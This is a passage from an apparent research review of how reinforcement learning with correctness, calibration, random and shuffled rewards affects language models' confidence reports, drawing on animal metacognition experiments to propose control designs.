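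Damani and colleagues took the correctness-only model and rewarded it for calibration, applying this training only to its analysis and confidence. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but the AUROC reached only 0.53. The model had mostly learned its average success rate, like the imaginary model that always states 70%. This is hard to explain if, as the elicitation view holds, the signal merely needed connecting to a report, because the same network's token probabilities held much better information and using it would have increased the reward. They suggest that the earlier training may have made the model's outputs too uniform to be a good starting point.

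*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It compares six reasoning models, which write at length before answering, with ordinary assistants built on the same base models. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, including on trivia, where long reasoning adds little accuracy. The reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven percentage points less accurate than its counterpart on a set of factual questions but had a higher AUROC (0.72, compared with 0.64).

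Damani and colleagues followed one model through RL, whereas Yoon and colleagues compared finished models whose training differed in many ways. Some of the reasoning models in that comparison had learned by SFT from another model's reasoning. Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model used an average of 92 tokens on HotpotQA, which leaves little room to reconsider an answer, while Yoon and colleagues' models explored alternatives and backtracked.

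Yoon and colleagues removed parts of one model's reasoning to see which mattered, then asked the model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for its confidence again. On trivia, its AUROC was 0.78 with the full reasoning, 0.73 without the alternatives and backtracking, and 0.69 with no reasoning. Removing the passage in which it discussed its confidence made little difference. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model overconfident but raised its AUROC to 0.84, because it then used almost only two levels of confidence, and these separated correct from incorrect answers well.

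Ordinary assistants improved as well when the researchers put three examples of such reasoning in the prompt. GLM-4's AUROC on trivia rose from 0.63 to 0.80 with no training. Whatever the reasoning models had gained from their training, much of it was a way of working that another model could pick up from examples. (Qwen3, which can switch its reasoning on and off, would be an even better comparison, but the paper prints identical figures for Qwen3 with reasoning and for another model, QwQ, on every test, so one set may be a copying error.)

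RL for accuracy therefore doesn't seem to have a single effect on self-monitoring. It can leave a model claiming certainty about everything while its probabilities remain informative. If it also teaches the model to try alternatives, the model can use its written reasoning to gauge its confidence. Damani and colleagues found that further correctness-only training did almost no harm on Qwen3-8B, a model that already reasoned at length.

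A model that lowers its confidence after writing "but Pericles came later," though, is using a public cue, one available to any reader, just as observers could see the dolphin Natua hesitate. Damani and colleagues trained other networks to predict correctness from solutions with or without a written analysis of uncertainty. The analysis helped the small networks, but a network with 7 billion parameters did equally well without it, apparently because it could find the same weaknesses by reading the solution. Confidence based on written reasoning can be useful and accurate without any access to the model's internal state.

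### Rewarding at random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each answer a reward with a probability of 50%, whatever it said. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models improved little under random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly vanished on a competition held after its training data ended. Under Li and Liu's formula for ideal RL, random rewards should change nothing, because two answers with the same average reward keep their original relative odds.

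Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before RL, it did this in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code, and it was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. If both success rates had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised accuracy from 49% to about 59%, roughly half of the observed gain. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training, which is good evidence that RL had exposed an ability the model already had.

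It is less clear why random rewards should favour the habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a 2% probability can rise only to 2.4%, while one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Random updates might therefore favour what the model already does often. Runs without clipping did not reproduce the steady gain, though some improved or declined by chance.

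Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and proposed that stronger models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers, so fewer mistakes are rewarded. Others suspect that Qwen's gains come from memorisation. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the test's problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

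Neither account covers what Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained two copies of OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. One copy came from the end of main pretraining and the other from shortly into the next stage, which used more selective data. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same coin tosses. The later copy gained 4.5 points on average with one set of answers and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier copy gained 0.6 and 2.9. The quality of the rewarded answers was the same for both copies, so the difference in gains must come from the copies themselves.

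Mao and colleagues propose random rewards as a general test for latent abilities. They prove that such a reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so the model cannot have learned the task from it. A probe, by contrast, is trained on the correct answers. The prompt still matters. A copy trained on strings of random tokens reached up to 68.5% accuracy when the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% without one.

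However, the test is unreliable. Across the twelve copies from the later period, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10. The largest average gain came from four of eight runs. Selecting the best run by its accuracy also reintroduces the answer key, a problem the averages avoid.

When random rewards fail to improve a model much, the result is even harder to interpret than when they succeed. An OLMo 2 checkpoint from the end of main pretraining gained 4.3 points when trained with random rewards and 79.5 when trained with rewards for correct answers. The larger gain might reflect knowledge that random rewards were too weak to expose, or an ability that rewarding correct answers helped to build.

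### Random rewards for uncertainty reports

None of the researchers cited here has trained confidence reports with random rewards. If reports trained this way came to distinguish right answers from wrong ones on new questions, the model could not have learned the distinction from the reward, which would strongly favour the elicitation view. It would still be unclear whether the reports depended on the model's own state or on how difficult the question appeared, because pretraining could have taught the model about either.

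A negative result would be weak evidence, because Chen and colleagues found that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs more uniform. A model that usually states 95% might then state 95% every time, and its AUROC would fall to 0.5 regardless of what information it had about whether its answers were correct. A rare "I don't know" could disappear for the same reason. The experiment would need many runs and a model that already uses a range of confidence levels. It should also train only the confidence report, not the answers, since a change in accuracy could by itself alter the AUROC.

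Shuffled rewards, unlike random ones, would train the model not to distinguish between questions. Suppose researchers keep the Brier reward but grade each confidence report against the result of another question, chosen at random. The chance that the model answered that other question correctly is its overall accuracy, so its best strategy is to report that number every time. An ability to distinguish between questions that survived this training would have to be very deeply rooted, but its loss would not be evidence that the model never had it.

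### Animal controls as training designs

Animal researchers withheld feedback until the end of a block or stopped rewarding the uncertainty response. Both methods have counterparts in language model training.

| Control | Design for a language model | Who has run it, among the researchers cited here |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed, pooled feedback | One total score for many confidence reports | Park and colleagues came close, for other reasons |
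| Declining earns nothing | Training never rewards "I don't know", and the option to decline comes afterwards | Park and colleagues |
| Rewards shuffled across questions | Grading each report against the result of another question | Nobody for confidence reports |

Pooling scores across questions is a weaker control for a language model than for a monkey. In RL, the other questions' scores are noise that averages out over many rounds, so each report still gets credit for its own accuracy, though more slowly. Park and colleagues' evolution strategy succeeded with pooled scores of this kind. Pooled training could therefore teach a model to link its replies to visible features of a question about as well as ordinary training does.

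If errors are penalized, giving zero reward for "I don't know" still leaves an incentive to say it. The better control is to leave declining out of the training, as Park and colleagues did.

Damani and colleagues ran the opposite test. They rewarded a model with one point for a right answer, half a point for declining and nothing for an error, the same proportions as the pellets in Foote and Crystal's experiment with rats. Then they told the model never to decline and asked for its confidence. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for the model rewarded only for correctness and 0.69 for the model rewarded for its confidence. Training the model to decline had left some information that it could also use to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the reward, which teaches a model only whether its confidence is above one threshold.

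Shuffling has been taken further in research on topics other than confidence. Shuffling the preferences removed nearly all of the gain in OLMo's detection of injected concepts, so that gain depended on informative comparisons. For confidence, the most useful version would shuffle results only among questions of the same type. In the earlier example, a model gets 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right. Training on the shuffled results would still teach it to state 90% and 20%, but not to pick out the hard questions it happens to remember. If the association view is right, a second copy trained on the true results should do no better within each type. If it did better, it would have learned from the true results to use information that the type of question does not reveal.
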